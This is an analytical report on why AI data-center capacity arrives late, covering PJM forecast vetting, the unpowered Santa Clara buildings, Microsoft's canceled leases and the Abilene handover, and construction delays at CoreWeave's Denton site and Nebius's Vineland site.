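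Some of the remaining 13 GW may never be built, because a developer can ask for a study and still decline to sign once it learns how long it will wait. The tariff has clearly protected other customers. A data center that signs up and then uses little power must keep paying for much of the grid capacity that AEP Ohio built for it.

### How PJM checks the utilities' forecasts

PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, including Ohio and Virginia. Each year, its utilities report the large loads they expect, and PJM decides how much to add to its own demand forecast. PJM uses that forecast to set how much generating capacity it buys. If the forecast includes data centers that never open, households and businesses across the region pay for capacity they don't need.

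For its January 2026 forecast, PJM asked utilities to separate projects with a signed service agreement or a construction commitment from those with neither. It gave the uncommitted projects less weight, particularly in the first few years. PJM's near-term forecast was lower than the previous year's, partly because of this stricter vetting, but it still expected rapid growth over the following decade.

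Leaving out projects with only engineering letters would remove nearly two-thirds of the 47 GW that Dominion had under agreement in Virginia in 2025. Even the committed customers will increase their use slowly, so PJM also has to judge how quickly their demand will grow.

PJM can find duplicates more easily than a single utility can. If a developer applies to both Dominion and AEP Ohio for the same project, each utility might report the request in good faith, and PJM could notice the overlap if both provide enough detail. PJM can't compare requests in Texas or Georgia in the same way. Signed contracts are more useful for limiting duplicates there, because a developer that has to pay for 85% of its capacity in Ohio has a strong reason not to sign for the same project in Texas.

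## Santa Clara: finished buildings without grid power

A developer can sign an agreement with its utility, finish its building and still wait years for most of the power. Digital Realty, one of the world's biggest data-center landlords, and Stack Infrastructure, which is also developing Project Jupiter, are each in this position with a four-story data center in Santa Clara, California. *Data centers in Nvidia’s hometown stand empty awaiting power* (Gittelsohn and Ma, 2025) reported that both buildings were vacant and might stay that way for years because the city-owned utility, Silicon Valley Power, was not ready to supply them.

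The two buildings are small for an AI campus. Each should have 48 MW of IT power, so together they would have slightly less than one of the eight buildings at Abilene. Data centers of this kind mostly serve cloud customers who pay extra to be close to Silicon Valley. But the utility publishes schedules for most of the equipment the buildings still need, so outsiders can see what is delaying them.

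### How long the buildings have stood empty

| | Digital Realty (SJC37) | Stack (SVY02A) |
|---|---|---|
| Planned IT power | 48 MW | 48 MW |
| First application | June 2019 | 2021 |
| Building finished | Probably August 2024 | Probably by October 2024 |
| Initial capacity | 8 MW | 12 MW |
| More power expected, as of late 2025 | Before 2028 | 2027 |

Bloomberg's report by Gittelsohn and Ma described Digital Realty's building as an empty shell "roughly six years" after the company applied to build it. Those six years include time before the building existed. The California Energy Commission's *Walsh Committee Proposed Decision* (2020) dates the application to June 28, 2019, and a warehouse from 1946 still stood on the site in February 2021, according to CommercialSearch's *Digital Realty to Build New Silicon Valley Data Center* (2021).

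The evidence for a completion date is weak. *When Infrastructure Can't Keep Pace*, a post on a little-known blog, reports that the city closed the building permit in August 2024. If so, the building had been finished for about 15 months when Bloomberg's story appeared, and for about 28 months by December 2026.

STACK Infrastructure's building is even harder to date. The company's 2022 sales brochure, *Steps from the World's Innovators in this Coveted Critical Market*, offered "immediately available shell capacity" in what it also labeled a "proposed building". By October 2024, STACK was again advertising immediately available shell space in Santa Clara, and the building had probably been built by then.

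Both sites seem to have had at least some power supply. STACK Infrastructure said in *48MW of Flexible Capacity in the Center of Innovation* (2024) that the utility had committed power for the first 12 MW. Stack planned to fit out 6 MW once a tenant signed up and another 6 MW after that. datacenterHawk's *Digital Realty · SJC37* lists an initial phase of 8 MW at Digital Realty's site, and Digital Realty told Bloomberg that it was trying to obtain the "remaining power".

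At least a quarter of Stack's building was therefore idle for lack of a tenant. The power shortage may still explain why nobody had taken the space, since a tenant that expects to grow to 48 MW has little reason to move into 12 MW without knowing when the rest will arrive. Nico Procos, who runs Silicon Valley Power, told state lawmakers in January 2026 that landlords trying to attract a tenant need some certainty about their power supply four or five years ahead, according to the American Public Power Association.

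### Why the power takes longer than the building

High-voltage lines carry electricity to the city's receiving stations, which lower the voltage and feed a loop of 60-kilovolt (kV) lines. A substation beside Digital Realty's data center takes power from the loop and lowers the voltage again. Of this equipment, the developer builds only the substation.

Digital Realty's plans included a 90 megavolt-ampere substation, which is enough for the building's maximum facility power of 80 MW. The bottleneck is upstream, in equipment that many customers share. In *AI Energy Impacts*, Procos (2026) put the city's record demand at 746 MW, so a load of 80 MW is over a tenth of that record. He gave the system's capacity as 700 MW. Since demand has exceeded that figure, the limit is evidently approximate, but the system has little room for another large customer.

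The utility also can't use every line to its full rating. The loop that would serve Digital Realty has a receiving station at each end, so if a line fails, the other end can still supply the customers. Each end must therefore reserve enough capacity to carry load that the other normally serves.

Silicon Valley Power used to give developers "will serve" letters promising to supply them. It stopped in 2021 and began warning customers that its capacity was limited. A developer now goes through a study of how its load would affect the system, then signs a substation agreement that usually increases its power in steps. The utility bases those steps on what it thinks the grid can handle. A building can be finished in the first year of such an agreement but not get its full allotment until several years later.

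Even short new lines take a long time. The utility plans to build 2.24 miles of 115 kV line between its Northern and Kifer receiving stations. According to Silicon Valley Power's *System Expansion Plan Update* (2026), planning began in July 2021 and the line should be finished in March 2028. Construction takes only about 20 months of that time. The rest is for design, environmental review, permits, buying equipment and acquiring the right to cross other people's land.

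A larger line from Newark, across the county border, will bring more power into the city. Work on the demand forecast behind it began in June 2020. The state's grid operator approved the transmission plan in March 2022 and a year later chose LS Power to build the line. In June 2024, a local open-space agency and the state's consumer advocates filed protests with the California Public Utilities Commission. That November, the grid operator doubled the line's planned capacity from 500 MW to 1,000 MW. The commission gave its decision in March 2026, and LS Power broke ground in May. If the line enters service in mid-2028 as planned, the project will have taken eight years, about two of them for construction.

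Silicon Valley Power has to order equipment well in advance. It bought transformers for the Scott and Kifer receiving stations in January 2024, 17 months before it was ready to award the construction contract, according to its June 2025 update. Some circuit breakers have lead times of up to 176 weeks, nearly three and a half years. The last breakers should arrive by the end of 2027, about six months after the builders need them.

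The utility also has to keep the city supplied during the work. Crews can replace the wires on an existing loop only when the utility can take that loop out of service. The 2026 World Cup was a scheduling concern at the Northern station, presumably because Santa Clara's stadium hosted matches.

### The upgrade program and the position in late 2026

The program should raise the system's capacity from about 700 MW to about 1,300 MW. Silicon Valley Power told Bloomberg in November 2025 that it would cost $450 million, but in January Procos gave lawmakers two other figures, "$459 million+" on his slides and about $570 million in his remarks. Most of the dates below come from the utility's July 2026 update.

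| Project | What it adds | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | Up to 44 MW for four hours a day | 2026 |
| New wires on the 60 kV Northwest Loop | More capacity on existing lines | Early 2027 |
| 115 kV line, Northern to Kifer | A stronger link inside the city | March 2028 |
| Northern Receiving Station | An entry point for the new 230 kV lines | Second quarter of 2028 |
| 230 kV line from Newark | Up to 1,000 MW from outside the city | Mid-2028 |
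| Scott and Kifer Receiving Stations | More capacity to feed the local loops | Mid-2029 |
| 230 kV line from San Jose | Another route into the city | June 2030 |

Silicon Valley Power told Bloomberg that the upgrade was on schedule for completion in 2028. Yet its *System Expansion Plan Update* (2025), dated six days before the story, gave completion dates in 2029 for both the Scott and Kifer stations. The two statements may refer to different milestones. In the July 2026 schedule, the stations' new 60 kV equipment is due in the fourth quarter of 2028, and the remaining months are for closing out the project and demolishing the old equipment. The new capacity could therefore be usable by the end of 2028, with very little time to spare. Scott's completion date has already slipped by about a quarter, from early to mid-2029.

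By early December 2026, there was no public sign that either building had opened. Digital Realty had told Bloomberg that it was working to get power for the full 48 MW by the end of 2025, which looks optimistic given the utility's schedule. Stack said its agreement covered new power arriving through 2027. Smaller upgrades, such as the battery, might let the utility release some of that power early, but the battery can only cover short peaks and can't supply a data center around the clock. Full power for both buildings before late 2028 seems unlikely.

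The utility is also looking for ways to use its existing lines more fully. In April 2026, the City of Santa Clara announced a pilot with Nvidia and Emerald AI, a company whose software adjusts how much power data centers use. If a data center can cut its demand in the few hours when the grid is full, the utility might be able to connect it sooner. A landlord would still have to find tenants willing to accept those cuts.

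### What an empty shell costs, and why owners build it

Digital Realty's fully equipped American data centers cost an average of $13.3 million per megawatt, before the tenant's servers. The company spends 20–25% of that on the shell. This is a bare building, without most of the electrical and cooling equipment that a powered shell has. At those averages, Digital Realty's Santa Clara building would cost:

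Fully equipped: 48 MW × $13.3 million ≈ $638 million
Shell only: 20–25% of $638 million ≈ $128–160 million

At an illustrative 8% cost of capital, an empty shell costs its owner about $10–13 million a year, plus taxes and upkeep. Fitting out the whole building before the power arrived would raise that to about $51 million. The true figures are probably higher because Silicon Valley prices are higher than those used in these estimates. Owners therefore limit their losses mainly by waiting to install the equipment.

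Finishing late is also expensive. Suppose the equipped building would earn 10% a year on its cost, or $64 million. After paying $51 million for capital, the owner would make about $13 million a year. It loses that amount for each year that power is available but the building isn't ready. On these assumptions, finishing a year late costs about as much as finishing a year early. If rents are higher, finishing late costs more. Jordan Sadler, a spokesman for Digital Realty, told Bloomberg that the company was sometimes "a little early" but that "you don't want to be late".

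Finishing four years early is harder to justify on those numbers. If Digital Realty's shell was ready in August 2024 and gets full power in 2028, the wait will cost roughly $40–50 million, or 6–8% of the price of the equipped building. The company may not have expected the wait, since it applied in 2019, two years before the utility stopped issuing its letters. But the warehouse was still standing in early 2021, so Digital Realty could have postponed construction when the warnings began, unless it already had a commitment from the utility that it considered good enough.

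Owners usually reduce the risk by finding tenants early. The real estate broker CBRE found that tenants had committed to 74.3% of the capacity under construction in the United States. Digital Realty had leased about 61% of its pipeline. The two Santa Clara buildings look riskier. datacenterHawk lists both Digital Realty's and Stack's (*STACK Infrastructure · SVY02A*) as speculative, meaning that construction began without a tenant. Both companies declined to discuss leasing with Bloomberg.

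Speculative building made more sense in a market with almost no empty space. Stack cited a vacancy rate of 1.6% in Silicon Valley in its 2022 brochure. According to GovTech's *Silicon Valley’s AI Boom Hits a Wall*, the region added only 25.2 MW in the year to June 2025, for a total of 484.4 MW. The two empty buildings would increase that total by a fifth.

The owner of an unequipped shell can also change its plans. In 2022, Stack was offering air-cooled chillers, but by 2024 it was advertising that the building could support the chip-level liquid cooling that AI racks need. A completed building may also escape rules that apply to later ones. KQED's *Santa Clara, California’s Capital of Data Centers, Weighs More Regulations* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the city council asked staff to prioritize stricter air-pollution and water rules for new data centers.

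Other developers have kept applying to build despite the delays. Data Center Dynamics' *GI Partners secures planning permission for 72MW data center in Santa Clara* describes another project that could open in 2028 but is more likely to open in 2029 or 2030.

### Microsoft's chips and other cases

Microsoft had a related problem, a shortage of buildings ready for its chips. In November 2025, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that the company had chips "sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". Techzine's *Satya Nadella* reports that the host had asked Nadella and Sam Altman whether they agreed with Jensen Huang that there was no chance of a surplus of computing power in the next two to three years. Nadella replied that the immediate problem was power.

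Nadella's remark covered slow construction as well as a shortage of electricity. In TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory*, he describes the difficulty as getting "the builds done fast enough close to power" and says he lacks "warm shells", or powered shells. The Santa Clara buildings would not have helped him because they lacked enough power. He didn't say how many chips were unused, so his remark can't show how much computing capacity was idle. He also had a reason to reassure investors that demand was strong, although admitting to unused chips is a poor way to reassure them.

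Idle chips cost far more than an idle shell. Epoch AI estimates that servers and networks cost about $26 million per megawatt, compared with around $3 million for Digital Realty's bare shell. Chips also lose value quickly as better ones come out, whereas a shell may be nearly as useful after three years. A company with a choice should therefore leave buildings idle rather than chips, and order chips only when it is confident of when power will arrive.

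Similar problems have come up elsewhere. NEXTDC, an Australian data-center company, removed about A$140 million of signed contracts at its M3 site from its revenue forecast for the 2027 financial year after work on a power line stalled, according to Second Order by TKN's *AI Data Centers Stack* (2026), a newsletter. In Oregon, Amazon has filed a complaint alleging that a utility owned by Berkshire Hathaway denied it enough power for four data centers. Bloomberg's account does not make clear how many were finished.

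Nobody appears to have published a count of finished data centers that are waiting for power. Owners rarely announce that a building is empty, and public lists can get its status wrong. Cleanview has listed Stack's Santa Clara building twice under slightly different names, once as operating with 48 MW and once as planned, with 62 MW expected in 2028. Using the first entry would count 48 MW of idle space as working capacity, and adding the two would also count the same building twice.

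The closest thing to an official count is ERCOT's list of 17 Texas projects that needed only its approval to energize. But the list includes cryptocurrency mines as well as data centers, and its total includes future growth in demand, so it can't show how much finished AI capacity was idle.

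## Microsoft's canceled leases and what happened to the capacity

Microsoft was giving up data-center space nine months before Satya Nadella said the company had chips it couldn't plug in. In February and March 2025, analysts at the brokerage TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had canceled some leases and abandoned talks on more than 2 GW of other capacity. Investors worried that demand for AI computing might be weakening. Other companies reportedly took over some of the space, and by 2026 Microsoft was looking to rent computing capacity wherever it could.

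### What TD Cowen reported

The first analyst note came out on February 21, 2025. *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says* (Vlastelica and Purnell, 2025) reported the note's main finding, that Microsoft had voided US leases totaling "a couple of hundred megawatts". Microsoft had also let early agreements for over 1 GW at bigger sites lapse and dropped several deals of about 100 MW each.

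The second note followed on March 26. According to the note, as quoted in Keegan's *Microsoft cancels 2 gigawatts' worth of data centers, analysts say*, Microsoft had abandoned more than 2 GW in the US and Europe over six months that was "in process to be leased". Separately, it had canceled or deferred existing leases in the previous month. Microsoft had not yet leased the 2 GW, although headlines described all of it as canceled. The figure probably includes much of the gigawatt from the February note, since the periods overlap, so adding the two would count some sites twice.

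TD Cowen relied on "channel checks", which means asking landlords, suppliers and others in the industry what a company is doing. Landlords know when a tenant has left, so this is a good way to find out that plans have changed, but a worse way to find out why. According to DCD, a trade publication, the analysts could not tell whether Microsoft had ended some of its negotiations or only delayed them.

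Their explanation also shifted. In February, they suspected that Microsoft had more capacity than it needed. Three days later, they attributed the pullback to OpenAI's move toward other suppliers, such as Oracle, and called the overall effect "net neutral for third-party data center demand". In March, they cited both an oversupply and Microsoft's decision to forgo some new business from OpenAI, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Microsoft abandoned data centre projects* (2025).

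The analysts also pointed to a Wisconsin data center where Microsoft had paused construction. Their earlier checks indicated that Microsoft had intended it for OpenAI. Microsoft has since continued building in the state, where it has its Fairwater campus.

Microsoft did not dispute any of the figures. DCD noticed that it answered both notes with identical statements, saying it might "strategically pace or adjust" its infrastructure in some areas but would keep growing in all regions. Microsoft also said it still planned to spend over $80 billion on infrastructure in the fiscal year ending in June 2025. Mizuho analyst Jordan Klein thought the February news looked like "business as usual" for a company spending that much, and pointed out that many of the leases "were never officially signed".

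### What "canceled" covered

Microsoft's agreements with landlords ranged from binding leases to outlines that committed it to almost nothing. Its agreement with OpenAI affected how much space it needed.

| Agreement | What it commits Microsoft to | What Microsoft did by March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed lease | Rent for a fixed term, often ten years or more | Canceled a couple of hundred MW by February, then canceled or deferred more |
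| Statement of qualifications, which usually leads to a lease | Normally no rent until both sides sign the lease | Stopped converting these into leases |
| Letter of intent or similar early agreement | Usually nothing | Let more than 1 GW expire |
| Right of first refusal on OpenAI's new capacity | Nothing | Passed up some of the business |

In January 2025, Microsoft stopped being OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and instead got a right of first refusal, which gave it the first chance to supply any additional computing OpenAI needed. Microsoft could decline a request without breaking any contract, but it would then have less use for buildings it had lined up with OpenAI in mind.

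Only the leases gave landlords a firm claim to future rent. Data Center Frontier's *Does It Matter If Microsoft Is Cancelling AI Data Center Leases?* compares the couple of hundred megawatts canceled by February to about two large data centers. That is around a tenth of the 2 GW, though the later cancellations would raise that share.

A tenant can usually leave a signed lease early only by paying or by using an exit that the contract allows, such as one for late delivery of the building. TD Cowen suggested that Microsoft was using delays in buildings and power to justify canceling leases, as Meta had in 2022 when it canceled leases related to the metaverse. If so, the delays may have been real but not the main reason for the cancellations. A delay can let a tenant that has changed its mind leave at little cost, even when the landlord would have finished the building.

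### Who took over the space

TD Cowen's March checks indicated that Google had taken over some of the capacity abroad and Meta some of it in the United States, according to a Reuters report carried by Fidelity (*Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*). DCD instead reported that both companies took space in Europe. It is unclear how much of the 2 GW they took. The claim comes from the same analysts who reported the cancellations, so it is not independent evidence.

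OpenAI's work, meanwhile, went largely to Oracle and other partners. Google and Meta may therefore have filled buildings that Microsoft had meant for OpenAI, while Oracle arranged new ones for OpenAI elsewhere. In that case, total capacity under development would have risen, even though the best-known news was that Microsoft had canceled leases.

### Microsoft's shortage of capacity

In January 2025, a few weeks before the first TD Cowen note, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company was in a "pretty capacity-constrained place" and short of power and space. This does not contradict the analysts, because Hood was describing capacity Microsoft could use at the time, and much of what it gave up would probably not have opened for years. Some of it may also have been in the wrong places, since TD Cowen thought Microsoft's excess was mainly in areas where it could not easily switch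 the space to ordinary cloud work, which often has to be close to customers.

Nadella's forecast may have contributed to the cancellations. In February, he said "there will be an overbuild" of AI infrastructure and that Microsoft would be "leasing a lot of capacity in '27, '28". A company that expects a glut has good reason to give up expensive space now and rent more cheaply later.

But Microsoft needed more capacity well before 2027. It committed over $80 billion to renting computing from Oracle, CoreWeave, Nscale and Nebius, according to Sina's *微软重估AI算力租赁策略，退出多项高风险数据中心项目* (2026). One deal, reportedly worth $24 billion, was with the British neocloud Nscale for sites in England, Texas, Portugal and Norway. Microsoft would typically have leased a building and installed its own chips under the deals it had abandoned, whereas a neocloud supplies the chips as well. Renting from a neocloud probably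 costs more per megawatt, but the neocloud carries more of the construction risk.

The shortage continued into 2026. ifeng's *微软被曝终止与甲骨文云基础设施谈判，加剧芯片股回调* (2026) reported in June that Microsoft had turned to Amazon for extra capacity after outages at GitHub, Microsoft's service for software developers. The company said it was looking for computing power everywhere. It had also discussed renting more than $3 billion of cloud infrastructure from Oracle, but the talks reportedly failed because Oracle's public cloud lacked a security certification required for US government data. Oracle said details of the report were inaccurate.

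Microsoft then expected to spend $190 billion on capital projects in calendar 2026. By October, *Fortune* put the figure at about $170 billion. That is still about twice the $80 billion Microsoft had planned for the fiscal year in which it canceled the leases.

### The Abilene expansion

Microsoft also gained when OpenAI and Oracle dropped a possible 600 MW expansion next to Stargate's campus in Abilene, which they had announced in September 2025. Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reported on March 6 that they had dropped it after long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Another campus already under construction would provide the capacity instead, according to a source cited in *Oracle and OpenAI drop Texas data center expansion plan, Bloomberg News reports* (Babu and Singh, 2026).

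Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect", but its rebuttal dealt with the existing campus and a broader 4.5 GW agreement with OpenAI, as Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* points out. The companies had never finalized a lease on the expansion, so none was canceled. Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, confirmed that OpenAI had considered expanding the site but "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations".

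*The Information* reported that the "real reason" was power, which would not be ready for about a year. Tom's Hardware argues that OpenAI would then have been paying for Blackwell chips after Nvidia had released the next generation, Vera Rubin. This explains why OpenAI would not want Blackwell chips there, but OpenAI could presumably have installed Rubin chips instead, as Epoch AI expects Microsoft to do. Financing and a preference for other sites therefore seem like better explanations.

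Nvidia did not want the space to go to its competitor AMD. It reportedly paid the developer, Crusoe, a $150 million deposit and approached Meta about a lease. Microsoft took the site instead, and Crusoe (2026) announced the deal on March 27, three weeks after Bloomberg's report. The new campus has two buildings and its own power plant, with 900 MW of capacity.

The 900 MW looks half as large again as the 600 MW OpenAI gave up, but the two figures may measure different things. Each of Microsoft's buildings has 336 MW of IT power:

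2 × 336 MW = 672 MW of IT power

If OpenAI's 600 MW was also IT power, Microsoft's campus is only about 12% larger.

The change of tenant does not seem to have interrupted the work. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026) reports that land clearing began in November 2025, four months before OpenAI's withdrawal became public. Nothing was running there in July 2026. Crusoe plans to energize the first building in mid-2027, and Epoch AI projects that the two buildings will be operational in September and November 2027. They should hold about 1.48 million H100-equivalents, about 45% more than the eight Stargate buildings next door, while using less power.

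A list organized by tenant would show this as a 600 MW cancellation by OpenAI, even though the campus grew slightly and its development continued. A list organized by site is therefore more useful for forecasting how much capacity will be running in 2027.

### Other pullbacks in 2026

OpenAI also made smaller cutbacks abroad. By April, it had paused a project in Britain because of energy costs and dropped one in Norway, according to The Decoder. Google and Microsoft then made larger changes, mostly to capacity still being planned.

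| Reported in 2026 | Tenant and site | Size | What the tenant did |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Google, Cheyenne, Wyoming | 1.8 GW | Questioned the cost and progress under Crusoe, which left the project |
| October | Microsoft, Loughton, England | 50 MW | Ended its agreement with Nscale |
| November | Microsoft, Texas | 700 MW | Declined an option to expand at Nscale's campus |
| November | Microsoft, West Virginia | 1.35 GW | Withdrew from a letter of intent |
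| November | Microsoft, Oracle's cloud | Unknown | Declined to renew a rental contract |

Microsoft's three decisions about future sites cover 2.1 GW, about as much as it gave up in 2025. Of that, only the 50 MW at Loughton was under a firm agreement. The Texas expansion was always optional, and Microsoft's existing agreement there continues, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Passed on Nscale's Texas AI Expansion Option, Reuters Reports* (2026).

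The Wyoming project apparently kept its customer after losing its developer, Crusoe. Crusoe said on June 10 that it was pausing the project at a customer's request, and shares in Bloom Energy, a supplier, fell more than 9%. The energy company Black Hills later said work would continue without Crusoe. Google was negotiating with the remaining partners to buy the site's computing capacity, and the site was still due to open in early 2028.

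Nscale had planned to install 23,040 Nvidia chips at Loughton by early 2027, but grid officials said they could not supply enough power to the site until the 2030s (Wheatley, 2026, *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*). Nscale says it is still committed to the project and is looking for other sources of power, without which finding another tenant would not help.

In August, Anthropic agreed to take 460 MW for six years at Nscale's Monarch campus in West Virginia, according to Kobie (2026), in *Reports*. Monarch is probably the site for which Microsoft had only a letter of intent. If so, Anthropic has contracted for about a third of the capacity Microsoft gave up.

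The Oracle contract differs because it covered chips that were already running. Microsoft had rented them since 2023 for its Bing search engine. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026) reports that the older Nvidia chips no longer met Microsoft's specifications. When the rental ends, Oracle keeps the machines and can offer them to someone else.

### Falling demand or a change of plan

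If demand for computing were falling, sites that a tenant left would stay empty or attract new tenants only at lower rents, and the departing tenant would probably also cut its total spending. If the tenant had only changed its location or supplier, another company would probably take the site, and the original tenant's spending would continue elsewhere.

The 2025 cancellations look much more like a change of plan. Microsoft doubled its spending and was short of capacity within the year, and other tenants reportedly moved into some of the space. TD Cowen may still have been right that Microsoft had too much capacity "relative to its current demand forecast". That forecast had changed because OpenAI was taking work elsewhere, and it proved too low.

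Prices for older chips are another test of demand, because customers would probably drop those chips first if computing became plentiful. Oracle said in September 2026 that it was renewing contracts for four-year-old chips at 20% above the original price. Oracle had an interest in saying so and may have chosen its best examples. But if those renewals are typical, Microsoft's departure from Oracle is weak evidence about overall demand.

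The evidence from late 2026 is less clear. Sina reports that Microsoft was unhappy with high costs and late projects and was debating whether to sign any more deals with neoclouds. That could mean Microsoft expects to need less computing, or that it wants to build more itself and rent from suppliers it trusts to deliver.

Cancellations were also rising across the industry. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reported that an estimated $64 billion of planned investment was halted in the third quarter. That would be about 1.7 GW of fully equipped capacity at Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt, or over 6 GW if the figure covers only powered shells, at around $10 billion per gigawatt. *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry* (Christian, 2026) treated the number of failed projects as a sign of fundamental problems in the industry. But local opposition and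 missing power can halt projects, as can weak demand, and the total does not show how many tenants found space elsewhere.

Nscale's American sites should provide better evidence of whether demand is falling. If it quickly finds tenants for the 700 MW in Texas and the rest of the West Virginia capacity, Microsoft's withdrawal will look like another change of tenant. If both remain without tenants well into 2027 even though power is available, falling demand would become a more plausible explanation.

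## CoreWeave, Core Scientific and Nebius: schedules that slipped during construction

In 2025, data centers being built for two neoclouds, CoreWeave and Nebius, ran months late even though they had land, money, a tenant and crews at work. CoreWeave's landlord, Core Scientific, was converting a bitcoin mine in Denton, Texas, into a data-center campus. Nebius was waiting for a building in Vineland, New Jersey, from the developer DataOne. Both sites are now at least partly running, so their original schedules can be compared with what the builders delivered.

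### Denton, Texas

In late 2024, Core Scientific told investors it would "begin delivery" of powered space to CoreWeave by the end of June 2025. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2024) for the Denton conversion lists a cost of $635 million, a start date of November 1, 2024, and an end date of December 29, 2025.

With its next quarterly results, Core Scientific added 70 MW to the plan for Denton and said it would deliver 250 MW to CoreWeave by the end of 2025. It also disclosed permitting problems, which it said it had resolved, and said the site's infrastructure had changed because Nvidia's GB200 system was redesigned. By mid-2025, it was blaming weather and construction problems for delays. Knuhtsen and colleagues, who traced this guidance, suspect that an exploding transformer also contributed.

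Rain and wind stopped contractors from pouring concrete for about 60 days that summer, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in The Energy Mag's *Weather Disruptions Delay CoreWeave, Core Scientific AI Data Center in Texas* (2025). Another summary, GMT8 Press' *CoreWeave AI data center project delayed* (2025), says changes to the design drawings also contributed to the delay.

A satellite image from October 29, 2025, showed several buildings with no chillers. Chips can't run without cooling, so Core Scientific had no realistic chance of finishing the campus in the remaining two months. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* gives the capacity delivered so far.

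| Date | IT power at Denton (MW) |
|---|---|
| May 31, 2025 | 8 |
| December 31, 2025 | 67 |
| March 2, 2026 | 131 |
| July 3, 2026 | 262 |

Core Scientific kept its promise to begin delivery by June 2025, but with only 8 MW. The full 262 MW came about six months after the completion date in the state filing. An eighth building should add 20 MW by the end of May 2027.

Bad weather explains at most part of the delay. Sixty lost days are a third of six months, although a pause in concrete work can delay a project by more than its own length if the crews who come next have moved to other jobs. Core Scientific was also slow at another CoreWeave site, in Muskogee, Oklahoma, which the Texas storms can't explain. It broke ground there in November 2024, and Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Muskogee OK* still listed no power running at the site in July 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues think an experienced operator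 would have allowed for most of these problems in its schedule and budget.

The December figure probably overstates how much computing was running. Epoch AI describes half the campus as energized by then, but only 67 MW, about a quarter, was billable, meaning that Core Scientific could charge CoreWeave for it. Two weeks later, CoreWeave had just over 16,000 chips online at the site, according to internal messages described in The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI* (2026). At Core Scientific's site in Marble, North Carolina, 37 MW supports about 15,000 chips of a similar generation, according to Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Marble NC*. At that ratio, the Denton chips would need about 39 MW:

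16,000 chips × (37 MW ÷ 15,000 chips) ≈ 39 MW

Around the end of 2025, Denton had roughly 130 MW energized, 67 MW billable and perhaps 40 MW operational. A report could cite any of these figures as the capacity "delivered" that year.

### What the delay cost CoreWeave

In August 2025, CoreWeave expected to have over 900 MW of active power by year-end, according to Alpha Spread, a financial-data site. On November 10, CoreWeave cut that forecast to over 850 MW and lowered its spending plans. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, blamed "a third-party data center developer who is behind schedule" in the *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Knuhtsen and colleagues identify the developer as Core Scientific.

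The delay reduced CoreWeave's reported capital spending for the third quarter to $1.9 billion, from a planned $2.9–3.4 billion. CoreWeave was still buying equipment, but it does not count equipment as capital spending until the equipment is in service. The value of equipment and other infrastructure not yet in service rose by $2.8 billion in three months, to $6.9 billion. CoreWeave called this increase a direct result of the late deliveries. At $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networks, $6.9 billion would equip about 265 MW. The $6.9 billion covers every CoreWeave site, and some equipment is always waiting for installation, so the delay does not account for all of it.

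The customer affected by CoreWeave's delay, probably OpenAI, agreed to a later delivery schedule and a later end date, so the contract kept its full value. Oracle reportedly has a similar arrangement at Project Jupiter, where Blue Owl still collects the higher rent for as long as originally planned.

By the end of 2025, CoreWeave had more than 850 MW active across 43 data centers, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. It met its lowered target and missed the original one by about 6%, even though one of its largest sites had opened only a quarter of its planned capacity. A delay at one site does less harm to a company with dozens of sites than to one with a single campus. No landlord supplied more than about 20% of CoreWeave's contracted power, and Core Scientific, with about 590 MW under lease, supplied about that much.

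CoreWeave had tried to buy Core Scientific, which would have given it control of the construction. Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the deal in October 2025, and Intrator said they had wanted more than CoreWeave was willing to pay. CoreWeave has also started building some data centers itself, partly for more control over how they operate.

### Vineland, New Jersey

DataOne had never built a data center in the United States, but in March 2025 it promised to finish the first part of the Vineland site in about four months. Nebius' *We’re introducing the 300 MW New Jersey region and expanding to Iceland* gave the construction time as "just 20 weeks". DataOne's chief executive also published dates for the later phases. Knuhtsen and colleagues compared these dates with company statements and satellite images, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft-Nebius New Jersey* continues the record to July 2026.

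| Capacity | Promised in March 2025 | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| 25 MW | July 2025 | About October 2025 |
| 50 MW | September 2025 | January or February 2026 |
| 100 MW | December 2025 | Not by July 2026 |

In mid-December 2025, the Vineland site had roughly 25 MW energized, a quarter of what DataOne had promised by the end of the year. Nebius had separately committed to 100 MW of installed capacity across the company by the end of the year. Its sites in Kansas City and Iceland could count toward that total, so the Vineland shortfall does not by itself show that Nebius missed that target.

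DataOne built the shell very quickly, using precast concrete and prefabricated parts. The schedule then depended on the cooling and electrical work. A few suppliers delivered equipment late, which an executive on the project said had turned four months into six. Installation and testing also took longer than planned. In September, the executive still described the 50 MW building as almost ready to hand over, but images showed crews installing only enough chillers for 25 MW on the roof. They were still installing the second batch on December 15.

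Builders can shorten work on a shell more easily than work on the systems inside it. Prefabrication moves much of the structural work to a factory, and crews repeat the same few steps with similar panels. Cooling and power systems have many different parts from many suppliers, and one missing part can keep a whole section from running. Crews have to pipe and wire each chiller, then test the cooling and backup power together before the owner installs expensive chips. A faster shell therefore saves less time than it seems to, because the builder reaches the equipment stage sooner and waits there. Abilene's third and fourth buildings had a similar wait after their shells looked complete.

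The 25 MW figure is uncertain because Knuhtsen and colleagues inferred it from installed chillers, which indicate how much heat the building could remove but not how much electricity it had. Cleanview reports that the site gets only about 5 MW from the grid and that its first four gas engines left Norway in December. Reaching 25 MW in October would therefore have required another source, such as temporary generators. Some chips were evidently in place by November, when Nebius delivered a first batch of computing capacity to its customer, Microsoft.

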